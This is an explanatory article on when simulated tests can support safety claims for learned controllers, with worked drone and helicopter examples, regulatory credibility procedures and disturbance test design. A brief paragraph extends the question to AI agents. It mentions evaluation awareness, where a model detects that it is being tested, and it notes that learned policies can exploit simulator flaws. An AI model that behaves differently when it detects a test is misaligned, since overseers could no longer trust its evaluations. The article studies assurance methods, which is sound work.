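# Simulation as evidence for the safety of learned controllers and AI agents

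## Learned controllers, disturbances and the limits of simulated proof

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A drone's autopilot, for example, reads height, speed and tilt and sets the power of each rotor. Engineers traditionally derived the rule that connects measurements to commands. In a learned controller, or learned control policy, the rule is usually a neural network, and training finds it by trial and error, most often in a simulator, which is a program that computes how the machine would move. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results, which include legged robots that cross difficult terrain, arms that assemble parts, and racing drones that have beaten human champions.

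Anyone who wants to deploy a learned controller has to show that it stays safe when wind, friction, delay or wear disturb the machine. The usual way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, because a simulated crash doesn't injure anyone or damage equipment. The strength of that evidence depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the controller behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in the real system.

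### The closed loop

A controller and its machine form a closed loop. The machine has a state, which for a drone includes its position, velocity, tilt and rotor speeds. Sensors give the controller an incomplete and noisy observation of that state. The controller's policy computes a command from the observations so far, and physics determines the next state from the current state and the command. The sensors then measure the new state and the cycle repeats, often a hundred or more times a second. A simulator approximates the physics and the sensors but runs the same policy as the real machine.

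Because the controller works in a feedback loop, the size of a modelling error is a poor guide to its consequences. If the simulated rotors are 3% too strong, the real drone sinks slightly faster than it did in training, but the policy detects this and adds power, which removes most of the error's effect. If the real measurements instead arrive slightly later than the simulated ones, each correction comes after the drone has already moved on, and the next correction has to undo it. The drone may then swing more and more widely, and could crash.

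For this reason, Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap" from the "performance gap". The reality gap is how far simulated motions and observations diverge from real ones. The performance gap, which is the sim-to-real gap as defined above, is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected score in simulation and its expected score in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a perfect simulator is unattainable, but that a policy can transfer successfully without one if it tolerates the remaining differences.

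### Training by reinforcement learning

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The network controlling the arm starts with random weights. The simulator runs an episode, which is a fixed number of steps, and at each step it gives a reward of 0 if the puck is close enough to the target and −1 if it is not. The return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The training algorithm estimates which small changes to the weights would raise the expected return, makes them, and runs more episodes, so nobody has to program the pushing motion.

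The procedure needs a great many episodes, and a half-trained policy tries actions that can break the robot or hurt someone nearby. Both are reasons to train in simulation, and current simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors.

A learning algorithm raises the return by any means the simulator allows, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Peng et al. and Aljalbout et al. both warn of policies that score well by exploiting such errors and then fail on hardware. A test in the same simulator contains the same errors, so it will count that behaviour as a success.

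The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. Ordinary training maximises the expected return for one fixed set of parameters (masses, frictions, delays and so on). Domain randomisation maximises the average expected return over many sets, drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. They drew most of these at the start of each episode and held them fixed until it ended, but changed the observation noise and the time between actions (a simple stand-in for latency) at every step. They also gave the network a memory so that it could infer the properties of the puck and arm from the last few movements. They report that the trained policy performed about as well on the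 real arm as in simulation, with no training on the hardware.

Zero-shot transfer, in which a controller trained in simulation runs on hardware without further training, is now common. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses it for a cart that must swing up and balance a pole. *CrazyMARL* (2025) applies it to small drones that carry a load together on cables. During training, the simulator pushed a randomly chosen drone with up to 0.05 newtons and the load with up to 5 newtons. It also varied the motors and the starting positions, some with slack cables.

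Randomising a simulated drone's physical parameters during training can help a learned controller cope with variation in them. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on top of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. One trained with fixed parameters, and the other with masses, inertias and motor response times that varied by up to 10% either way. The randomised policy had a slightly lower reward during training (398 against 428), but over 1,000 simulated episodes with varied parameters it averaged 643, against 440 for the fixed-parameter policy. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) makes a fairer comparison between classical and learned controllers by tuning both to drones whose mass, inertia and thrust varied by 20% or 40%. The learned controllers gained more from this, but every controller did worse on the varied drones than it had with no variation.

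These two comparisons measure tolerance only of variation that someone thought to include. They don't show whether the real machine falls within that range. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) has to assume that it does, because its mathematical analysis of transfer requires the real system to be one of the simulators used in training.

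### What can disturb a controller

A disturbance is an influence on the machine that the controller does not choose. The most obvious disturbances are external forces, such as a gust, a collision or a swinging load. Aljalbout and colleagues list atmospheric turbulence among the effects that simplified models cannot fully capture, because tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

The machine's parameters can also change so that it no longer matches the model, as when a parcel is heavier than expected or a bearing has worn. A motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which falls under load and with age and temperature. Simulators rarely include this, so a policy that calls for full power late in a flight may get less power than it ever did in training.

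Sensor noise is easy to simulate badly. Many simulators add an independent random error of fixed size to each reading. Real errors often depend on what the machine is doing and persist from one reading to the next. This persistence matters when readings are averaged. The average of ten height readings with independent errors of 10 centimetres is off by about 3 centimetres, but if all ten share the same error, the average is still off by 10.

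Delay is the time between an event and the controller's effect on it. Real motors lag behind their commands, the electronics that drive them add some hundreds of microseconds, and radio links delay or lose messages. A fault is the failure of a part, such as a dead rotor or a frozen sensor. Real robots often have protective routines for faults, such as a gradual stop after a long loss of communication. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators almost never include such routines, so a fault can put the policy into a situation it was not trained for.

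Engineers also distinguish between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, a distinction that applies to all these kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is variation inherent in the process, such as the exact sequence of gusts on a given day. Epistemic uncertainty is error from not knowing the process well enough, such as a wrong figure for how a motor weakens with age. Domain randomisation represents both by drawing random numbers, but more measurements can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

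Those measurements are part of validation, which means measuring how closely a simulator matches reality for a stated use. Verification is narrower and checks that the simulator solves its own equations correctly. An approval body may ask for the result as a credibility assessment, a documented judgement of whether it may rely on the simulator for a stated purpose. The system's operational domain then needs to be compared with the simulator's domain of validation. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is declared fit to work, such as gusts of up to 10 metres per second and parcels of up to 2 kilograms. The domain of validation is the set of conditions in which somebody has compared the simulator with real measurements. If nobody has made that comparison in gusts above 6 metres per second, any number of simulated landings in gusts of 9 metres per second would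 still be extrapolation.

### Why older methods of assurance do not carry over

Control engineers had ways of dealing with disturbances long before neural networks, and the main one is the stability margin. The linear model that Hu and colleagues use illustrates what a stability margin requires. In this model, the machine's next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the present state, u is the command and w is a random disturbance. The matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. An engineer who knows these matrices, and how the sensor readings relate to the state, can directly calculate the best controller, which has the form u = −Kx. If the sensors do not fully measure the state, an estimate replaces x. With this controller, the matrix A − BK governs the motion, and any deviation dies away if all the eigenvalues of that matrix are smaller than 1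 in magnitude.

A stability margin is the amount by which the real machine may differ from the model before the control loop becomes unstable. A gain margin of 2 means that commands may act twice as strongly as modelled before this happens. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency at which the loop's amplification equals one gives the extra delay the loop can tolerate. For example, a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.79 radians) at 10 radians per second allows about 79 milliseconds of extra delay.

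Every number in this calculation comes from the model. A trained network has no single K, because its response to a measurement changes with the state of the drone. An engineer can approximate the network by a linear rule near steady hovering and calculate a useful margin there, but a gust that tips the drone by 40 degrees takes it well outside the region where the approximation holds. A and B would also come from the simulator, whose accuracy is in doubt.

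Aviation has a second safeguard in its software standard, DO-178C, which centres on traceability. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. An assessor can follow these links in both directions to confirm that the code meets every requirement and that no code is there without a reason.

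Requirements cannot be traced to the trained weights of a neural network. A network may have millions of weights, and which ones matter depends on the input, so nobody can trace the effect of a single weight on the output. The weights come from data, whereas the values in a hand-written yaw controller come from physics or a requirement. The quantities that the network computes along the way often have no meaning that a requirement could refer to. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives, and offers a workaround that is valid only at the lowest of the four software levels it could apply to. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where it would be minor and the objectives for detailed requirements no longer apply. The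 workaround therefore cannot be used for a controller whose failure could crash an aircraft into people on the ground.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) presents non-determinism as part of the same problem, because a test proves little if the same input can give a different output next time. This overstates the difficulty for controllers with fixed weights, which ordinarily return the same command for the same input. Durand and colleagues limit their own proposal to models that behave this way. The objection applies fully to language models, which usually pick each word partly at random.

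New standards are being drafted, but they will cover reinforcement learning last. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the main draft, limits the first issue to supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and to level C at most. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft due at the end of 2026, and a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027. The European regulator is slightly ahead, as the draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment extends to reinforcement learning.

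Durand and colleagues propose replacing traceability with an estimate of how often the network fails across the operational domain, treating it as a closed box. Their case is easier than that of a learned controller, since their network only recognises a runway and conventional software checks its output before anything moves. Still, their proposal shows that when nobody can inspect the reasoning in the code, the safety argument rests on statistics, most of which come from simulation.

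### A drone that lands in gusts

For example, a delivery drone might use a learned controller to land on a marked pad in gusty wind. Its developers simulate 10,000 landings, each with an independent draw of gusts, parcel weight, battery condition and sensor noise. A landing fails if the drone misses the pad, tips over or hits the ground too hard, and five of the landings fail.

The controller failed in 5 of 10,000 simulated runs, an observed failure rate of 0.05%. Another 10,000 runs might have produced three failures or eight, so the rate needs a confidence interval. Using the exact two-sided 95% interval, the developers can state that the failure rate in the simulator is between about 0.016% and 0.12%.

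"In the simulator" is an essential part of that statement. Let ŝ be the observed rate of 0.05%, s the rate that the simulator would show after endless runs, and r the rate for real landings. Then

|r − ŝ| ≤ |ŝ − s| + |s − r|

The simulated estimate ŝ differs from the real failure rate r by at most the sampling error, |ŝ − s|, plus the sim-to-real gap, |s − r|, where s is the true failure rate in simulation. This sim-to-real gap is the performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues when a failed landing scores 1 and a good one scores 0.

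Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. Suppose that the simulated air near the ground is too smooth and that the real drone fails in 1% of its landings. If the developers now simulate a million landings and see 500 failures, their interval for the failure rate narrows to between 0.046% and 0.055%, but the real rate is still about twenty times as high. A simulator with harsher gusts than the real site would instead overstate the danger. That is a safer error, but the developers cannot tell from the simulated runs alone which of the two they have made.

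Only real-world evidence can show that, and real landings are scarce. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent landings without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n for large n (the "rule of three"). After thirty landings without a failure, that bound is about 10%. To reach the simulator's figure of 0.12% by flying alone, the developers would need about 2,500 landings without a failure. The landings would also have to be independent, so the bound would not hold for thirty landings on the same calm afternoon.

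Aviation's targets are much stricter. In an illustrative table, Durand and colleagues allow a failure to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches, which would take 30,000 approaches without a failure to demonstrate. For a catastrophic failure the table allows one in a billion, which would take three billion. Simulation is attractive because it can run trials on that scale and flying cannot. But a claim of one in a billion also needs a sim-to-real gap of about that size or smaller, which no flight programme could measure directly. The safety case then also has to rely on validation of the simulator, mathematical bounds on the gap, paired trials (one test condition run both in simulation and in reality to compare the outcomes), and staged testing (a sequence of increasingly realistic and risky tests, each with a condition for moving to the next).

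The same question arises for AI agents, because developers also test them in artificial settings before release. These agents are systems built on a language model that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Nobody has equations of motion for the offices, websites and people an agent works with, and some models show evaluation awareness, which means detecting that they are being tested. Can the kind of evidence that might justify trusting the drone also justify deploying an agent?

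## How a simulator is shown to be accurate enough

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not another. For example, one that predicts a drone's battery life well may not reliably predict how the drone lands in a gust. A credibility assessment therefore begins with a stated use and collects evidence that the simulator is good enough for it. EU law requires this assessment when the maker of a driverless vehicle uses simulation to support its approval. Part 4 of Annex III to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the procedure, which is the same whether engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed the rules for automated parking but did not change Part 4. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA),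 shows that proposed UN rules on automated driving also deal with simulator credibility.

Under Part 4, the manufacturer validates the simulator and records the work in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The outcome is an envelope, the set of conditions in which simulated results may count as evidence. The regulation covers only road vehicles, but its steps also suit the delivery drone that lands in gusts.

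### Stating the use and tracing the data

The manufacturer first describes the toolchain (all the linked models and programs), states what the simulated tests are for and justifies the assumptions behind the models. The drone's developers want to estimate how often it misses the pad in gusts of up to 10 metres per second. They might assume that the wind at any moment is the same across the whole drone. This is harmless for a broad gust, but it leaves out the small eddies, common near the ground, that lift one rotor and push down another. Once the assumption is written down, an assessor can see which disturbances the simulator cannot represent.

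How much scrutiny each model needs then depends on a criticality assessment, which covers how badly someone could be hurt if the model were wrong and how strongly the simulated results influence the finished system. Some models need the full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor has discretion over the rest. The drone's gust model would need the full assessment, because nearly all the evidence about its failure rate comes from simulated landings.

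Data pedigree is the record of where the data came from and how good they are. The manufacturer has to document its validation data, show that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and describe how it calibrated the model. Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters until the output fits the measurements. If the drone's developers measured wind once a second on a mast 200 metres from the pad, their data contain almost nothing about gusts that last less than a second. Part 4 does not expressly require the manufacturer to keep calibration data and validation data apart. A model will usually fit the data its developers tuned it to, so an assessor should ask whether the two sets overlap.

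The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval and be able to repeat any random run exactly. For the drone, this would let an assessor replay each of the five failed landings.

The manufacturer must also show that the people who run the simulator are competent, by applying ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or something similar. It appears that the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff with its own, though the sentence on this is awkwardly worded.

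### Checking the program and its inputs

Verification comes next and needs no real-world data. Code verification checks for logical and numerical flaws, for instance by running a problem with a known answer. A simulated drone that loses all power in still air should start falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

Calculation verification estimates the error that comes from solving the equations in finite steps. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of 10 milliseconds and the drone lands, on average, 31 centimetres from the centre of the pad in gusts of 6 metres per second. With steps of 5 milliseconds the average distance is 32 centimetres, and with 2.5 milliseconds it is 32.5. Each halving of the step changes the result by half as much as the one before, so the result is converging to 33 centimetres, and the original step size causes an error of about 2 centimetres.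 Part 4 requires manufacturers to document such errors and keep them too small to affect validation.

The manufacturer must also vary the inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. This matters more for a learned controller than for a hand-written one, because a controller can learn to exploit a flaw that a few thousand scattered checks missed. Part 4 adds no requirement for controllers trained in the simulator under assessment. Developers could address this omission by checking whether the motions the trained policy produces are physically possible.

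Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. In the simplest method, which Rylko, van 't Hoff and colleagues, in *Rotorcraft Flight Simulation to Support Aircraft Certification*, describe for helicopters, the analyst changes one input slightly, notes the change in the output, and multiplies that rate of change by the uncertainty of the input. Squaring these products, adding them and taking the square root gives the combined input uncertainty:

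u_inp = √[(∂y/∂θ₁ · u₁)² + (∂y/∂θ₂ · u₂)² + …]

Here y is the output, θ₁ and θ₂ are inputs, and u₁ and u₂ are their uncertainties. Suppose the drone's drift grows by 5.2 centimetres for each extra metre per second of gust, and the developers know the gust speed to within 0.5 metres per second. Gust speed then contributes 2.6 centimetres of uncertainty. If the parcel's weight and the control delay contribute 1 centimetre each, the combined uncertainty is about 3 centimetres. Gust speed accounts for about three quarters of the sum of squares, so a better wind sensor would reduce the uncertainty more than a better scale would.

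This method is valid only near the chosen input values. A learned policy can respond very differently when a gust is slightly stronger. For strongly nonlinear systems, Rylko and colleagues recommend methods that sample the whole range of inputs. These may need thousands or hundreds of thousands of runs, so analysts often replace the simulator with a faster approximation, which has its own errors.

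### Comparing the simulator with reality

To validate a simulator, the manufacturer chooses metrics and a measure of fit between their simulated and real values, then shows that the fit meets a threshold. A metric might be the rate at which a sensor detects pedestrians, the vehicle's speed over time, or the moment at which it starts to brake. The scenarios have to cover as much of the operational domain as possible.

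The manufacturer may validate the parts of the simulator, the integrated whole, or both. Validating only the parts would satisfy the wording but would be weak evidence for a closed loop. A motor model and a sensor model that are each slightly slow could both pass, yet together add enough delay to make the drone swing.

Validating only the whole system has a different weakness, because a controller that corrects for disturbances also hides errors in the model. Rylko and colleagues describe this problem in electric aircraft that take off vertically and always fly with computer stabilisation. Control inputs and aircraft motions are then so closely linked that important physics can be "masked". The drone's developers could reduce the problem by also replaying recorded motor commands through the simulator with the controller switched off, so that any error builds up visibly.

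The main weakness of Part 4 is that the manufacturer sets the threshold and that the regulation gives no figure for any metric. The manufacturer has to justify why its "tolerance for sim-real correlation" is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but can choose whether to carry out its own physical tests.

Part 4 seems to use "correlation" for agreement in general, which leaves a manufacturer free to check its gust model with the statistical correlation coefficient. That coefficient would be a perfect 1 even if every simulated gust were half as fast as the real one. The force of the wind on a solid body grows with the square of the wind's speed, so the force on the simulated drone would be only a quarter of the real force. Comparing average wind speeds would catch this error, but a simulator can match the average and still leave out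 the quick changes near the ground that disturb a drone just before touchdown.

There is good reason not to write a single error limit into law, since an error of 20 centimetres matters a great deal for a drone that lands on a small pad and hardly at all for one that surveys fields. The regulation also forbids approval based on simulation alone and requires the authority to conduct or witness physical tests, such as tests of lane keeping and collision avoidance. Those tests check the vehicle in selected scenarios but do not measure the simulator's accuracy in the remaining scenarios. The new annex on automated parking is stricter about its own physical tests, because the authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

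Meeting a threshold is also stronger evidence if the manufacturer cannot adjust the threshold after seeing the results. Under Part 4, the manufacturer chooses the threshold in the analysis before validation, but does not have to agree it with the authority at that point. The equivalent guidance for helicopters, summarised in *Preliminary Guidelines for a Requirements-Based Approach to Certification by Simulation for Rotorcraft* (van 't Hoff, Lu and colleagues, 2022), requires the applicant and the authority to agree on what counts as sufficient accuracy before anyone develops the simulator.

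### Uncertainty and safety margins

The last step in Part 4 is to estimate how far the simulator's results could be wrong. The manufacturer describes the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and carries this uncertainty through the toolchain to the final result. The manufacturer should also try to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. If the result is uncertain, the manufacturer has to add "proper safety margins", but the regulation has no formula for them.

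The helicopter guidance does have formulas. It comes from Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), an EU-funded project of universities and research institutes with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, which EASA advised. The project starts from the fact that measurements are wrong too. The gap between simulation and measurement, called the validation error, therefore mixes the model's own error with several others. Rylko and colleagues combine the uncertainty from those other sources as

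u_val = √(u_num² + u_inp² + u_r²)

where u_num comes from the numerical solution, u_inp from the inputs and u_r from the real-world measurement. The model's own error then lies within u_val of the validation error.

Suppose the real drone drifts by an average of 36 centimetres in gusts of 6 metres per second, compared with 31 in the simulator, so the validation error is 5 centimetres. Calculation verification gave a numerical uncertainty of 2 centimetres, and sensitivity analysis gave an input uncertainty of 3. The measured average is uncertain by 6 centimetres because there were only a few test landings. Together, these give a u_val of √(4 + 9 + 36), or 7 centimetres, so the simulated drift could be as much as 12 centimetres too low or 2 centimetres too high.

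Rylko and colleagues consider a model as good as the data can show if its validation error is no larger than u_val. The drone's simulator passes this test, with an error of 5 centimetres and a u_val of 7, but partly because the measurements are poor. With nine times as many independent landings, the measurement uncertainty would fall from 6 centimetres to 2, and u_val to about 4. The simulator would then fail with the same 5-centimetre error, so a developer who used this test alone would have a reason to measure badly.

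Safety margins remove that incentive, because poor measurements then weaken the final claim. If the errors follow a normal distribution, doubling u_val gives about 95% confidence, so the simulator might understate the drift by up to 5 + 14 = 19 centimetres. Suppose the edge of the pad is 100 centimetres from its centre, and all five simulated failures were landings beyond that edge. A cautious developer would count every simulated landing more than 81 centimetres from the centre as a failure. If 60 of the 10,000 simulated landings were that far out, the observed failure rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.6%. Even this rate may be too low, because the 19 centimetres limits only the error in the average drift, and the error in a single landing can be larger.

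### Predicting beyond the tested conditions

Part 4 has little to offer where there are no measurements. It requires the manufacturer to validate the toolchain in enough scenarios to ensure that it works equally well in all the others. No choice of scenarios can guarantee that. The helicopter guidance treats prediction beyond the tests as a separate problem, and van 't Hoff and colleagues define four domains for it:

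- The domain of physical reality is where the model's physical laws and approximations hold well enough.
- The domain of validation is where test data exist. Between the tested points, the applicant can interpolate.
- The domain of prediction is where the applicant wants to use the results.
- The domain of extrapolation is the part of the domain of prediction that lies outside the domain of validation. It must still lie inside the domain of physical reality.

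Ideally, a simulator is used to make predictions only within the range of conditions for which it has been validated. In practice, applicants use simulation because some tests are dangerous or expensive, so they usually have to extrapolate somewhat beyond that range.

The guidance then calls for judging influence (how much the approval decision depends on the simulation), predictability (how far the predictions go beyond the data) and credibility.

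| Level | Influence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps to prepare flight tests and earns no credit towards approval | Interpolation only |
| 2 | Helps to choose which critical points to fly | Mostly interpolation, with extrapolation only as far as existing rules accept |
| 3 | Replaces some of the flight tests for a requirement | Limited interpolation and extensive extrapolation |
| 4 | Replaces all the flight tests for a requirement | Extrapolation only, with no flight data for the complete model |

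Credibility is the confidence that the results deserve, and the applicant has to show more of it when the other two levels are higher. The assessment includes a confidence ratio, M/U, where M is the margin between the predicted value and the limit that the aircraft must not cross, and U is the uncertainty of the prediction. Rylko and colleagues suggest minimum ratios from 1.0 for the least demanding uses to 1.4 for the most demanding, but they call these values purely notional. The 1.4 is modelled on the safety factor of 1.5 that engineers use for aircraft structures.

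The guidance also limits which models an applicant may use to extrapolate. If a model of the whole aircraft only reproduces patterns in test data, without representing their physical causes, the applicant may use it only to interpolate. By the same reasoning, a neural network trained on recorded flights would not be a sound basis for predicting how a drone behaves in winds stronger than any in the recordings.

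### A helicopter in a crosswind

*Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, by van 't Hoff, White and colleagues, describes how the RoCS team tried out the process on the AW109 Trekker, a light twin-engine helicopter, with flight data and a simulation model from Leonardo. European rules require a helicopter to remain controllable near the ground in wind of at least 17 knots (31 km/h) from any direction, at every altitude where it may take off or land. To show this, applicants normally move the aircraft and its crew to a high-altitude test site. The team imagined an applicant who flies tests up to 7,000 feet and relies on simulation up to 12,000, where the air is thinner and the rotors produce less thrust. Existing guidance allows extrapolation by only 2,000 feet. The case therefore had the highest level of influence and the second-highest level of predictability.

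The main quantity of interest was the pedal position that holds the helicopter's heading in a wind from the right. The pedals control the tail rotor, and if the pilot has to press one almost to its stop just to hold steady, little control remains for a gust. The team borrowed its tolerances from the European standard for training simulators:

| Quantity | Allowed difference from flight |
|---|---|
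| Control positions | ±5% |
| Pitch angle | ±1.5° |
| Bank angle | ±2° |
| Engine torque | ±3% |
| Yaw rate after a control input | ±10% or ±2° per second |

The team noted that 5% may be too generous for the pedals in the worst wind direction, where the remaining travel is smallest.

Numerical error alone made the predicted pedal position uncertain by 3.2%, which the team considered comparatively large. A further check compared how the real and simulated helicopters turned in response to pedal movements of different frequencies. It combined the differences in the size and timing of their responses into a single mismatch score, with a guideline maximum of 100. The model passed narrowly, scoring 97.3, but the check covered hovering without wind, whereas the requirement concerns wind.

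To extend the results to 12,000 feet, the team fitted a straight line to the model's error against altitude and estimated that the model's own uncertainty there would be 4.1% of pedal travel. Even if nothing else were uncertain, the strictest confidence ratio of 1.4 would then require a margin of about 5.7% of pedal travel. But there were too few flight data below 7,000 feet to establish a trend, so the team also used measurements from higher altitudes, which its imaginary applicant would not have had. The 4.1% estimate therefore does not show how well the method predicts unseen conditions.

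Test pilots who flew the model in a simulator found a more serious problem. With wind from the left, the simulated helicopter remained controllable up to 40 knots. Van 't Hoff and colleagues call that speed excessive, because the model fails to reproduce the control problems that limit the real aircraft when wind comes from the left or from behind. In winds from those directions, the main rotor's wake disturbs the tail rotor, which can also be caught in its own recirculating air. The model did not represent either effect well enough, so it made the helicopter look safer than it is. The original model had been checked against data from normal flight but not from low-speed flight near the ground.

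The choice of manoeuvre also affected the result. A pilot met the target standard in the traditional test, in which steady flight through calm air at the equivalent speed stands in for a 30-knot wind from behind and to the left. When the pilot had to hold the helicopter over a fixed point in that wind in simulation, the task took more effort and accuracy dropped to only adequate. The simulated aerodynamics were in theory identical in both tests, but the hover required faster corrections and so exposed different faults in the model. Learned policies could also differ in how quickly they make corrections, so a simulator that is accurate enough for a gentle controller may not be accurate enough for an aggressive one.

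The team concluded that simulation cannot yet fully replace flight tests for this requirement. Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues reach a similar view for helicopter requirements as a whole in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023). Leonardo has still used simulation as part of real approvals, for landings without engine power in the AW189 and for loss of tail rotor effectiveness in the AW169. For new kinds of vertical take-off aircraft, EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) explains how piloted simulation can replace some or all of the traditional flight tests of handling.

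### Grading the effort by risk

NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) also tie the effort of a credibility assessment to risk. Their standards, NASA-STD-7009 for models and simulations and ASME V&V 40 for medical devices, base risk on both the model's influence on a decision and the harm that a wrong decision could do. Under NASA-STD-7009, decision-makers see a simulation's results alongside its grades on factors such as validation and the pedigree of its inputs. Under V&V 40, the developer sets a goal for each credibility factor in proportion to the risk and has to justify it. Neither standard has a single accuracy threshold for all uses, so both leave much the same judgement to the developer and the reviewer as Part 4 does.

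In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, but only as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas controllers. An artificial pancreas is a closed loop in which a controller reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump for someone with type 1 diabetes. The simulator contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different parameters for the same equations, which describe how the body absorbs a meal and responds to insulin. Developers who had tested a controller on these patients could skip the animal trials, but they still needed human trials before the device could go on sale.

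The limit was sensible because the first version had important gaps. It was designed around single meals and left out how a person's sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. Later versions added that variation and a better model of how the body reacts when blood sugar falls too low. Low blood sugar is the most immediate danger when a controller gives too much insulin, so the early simulator, like the helicopter model, was weak in the conditions where accuracy mattered most. Exercise, stress and illness also change a person's need for insulin, and meal tests alone reveal little about their effects.

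### The gust model at 10 metres per second

The drone's developers have compared their simulator with real landings in gusts of up to 6 metres per second, but they want approval for up to 10. Suppose their model treats wind force as proportional to wind speed, and the drone's drift is roughly proportional to that force. The drift at 6 metres per second, corrected for the known error, is 36 centimetres, so the model predicts 60 centimetres at 10 metres per second, which is 40 centimetres short of the edge of the pad. The validation flights gave an uncertainty of 7 centimetres, so the confidence ratio is 40/7, or 5.7, far above the strictest suggested minimum.

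But if the force grows with the square of the wind speed, the drift at 10 metres per second is 36 × (10/6)², or 100 centimetres, which puts the average landing on the edge of the pad. Either kind of model can fit the data at 6 metres per second, so those data cannot show which is right. The ratio of 5.7 was misleading because its uncertainty included only errors the developers had seen within the domain of validation. If they include the 40-centimetre disagreement between the two laws, the ratio falls to just under 1.

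Test flights in gusts of 8 metres per second could show whether the linear law or the square law is correct. The linear law predicts a drift of 48 centimetres and the square law 64, and the difference of 16 centimetres is more than twice the uncertainty of the earlier measurements. Until the developers make those flights, their simulated landings support approval only for gusts of up to 6 metres per second.

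## Simulated tests under disturbances

Even with a validated simulator, the delivery drone's developers have to decide which landings to simulate. Their failure rate of 0.05% depends on the disturbances they sampled as well as on the controller, which would have failed less often in gentler gusts. A test campaign therefore needs a written design, fixed in advance, that specifies the disturbances, their ranges, how they combine and what counts as a pass.

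### Designing a campaign

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes the following disturbances for testing learned controllers, and tries out part of the list on a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest:

| Where it acts | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked view | 0 to 50% of the field of view |
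| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Motors | Slow response | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Motors | Random noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (18 metres per second) |
| Surroundings | Fog | Density of 0 to 1 |

The list also includes moving obstacles. The ranges should extend somewhat beyond the operational domain to show where the controller begins to fail and how close that point is to normal use.

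Developers can test a grid of fixed levels of each disturbance within these ranges to find where the controller fails, or draw values at random from a realistic distribution to estimate how often it fails. The share of failures on a grid is not a failure rate, because the grid gives a rare storm the same weight as ordinary weather.

Testing six disturbances at five levels each takes 25 conditions if developers vary one disturbance at a time and keep the others at their normal values, but 15,625 if they test every combination. Varying one at a time can miss serious failures, though. A drone might cope with a gust because it corrects quickly, and with a sensor delay in still air because it has little to correct. When both occur at once, it has to make large corrections and makes them late. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) reports that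 combined disturbances raised the failure rates of learned drone-landing controllers by up to 60% when training had not prepared the controllers for them.

A small experiment can separate the effects of disturbances by testing them both singly and together. Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2022), in *Application of deep reinforcement learning for attitude control of a satellite*, trained four controllers to turn a simulated 6-kilogram satellite. One was trained without disturbances, one with noisy gyroscopes, one with errors in the satellite's assumed mass distribution, and one with both. The controller trained without disturbances tolerated the changes in mass distribution but pointed less accurately when the gyroscopes were noisy. Training with the noise did not fix this and sometimes prevented the controller from learning well. The simulated satellite calculated its orientation by adding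 up gyroscope readings, so small errors accumulated. Developers therefore can't assume that a controller will tolerate a disturbance just because it was trained with it.

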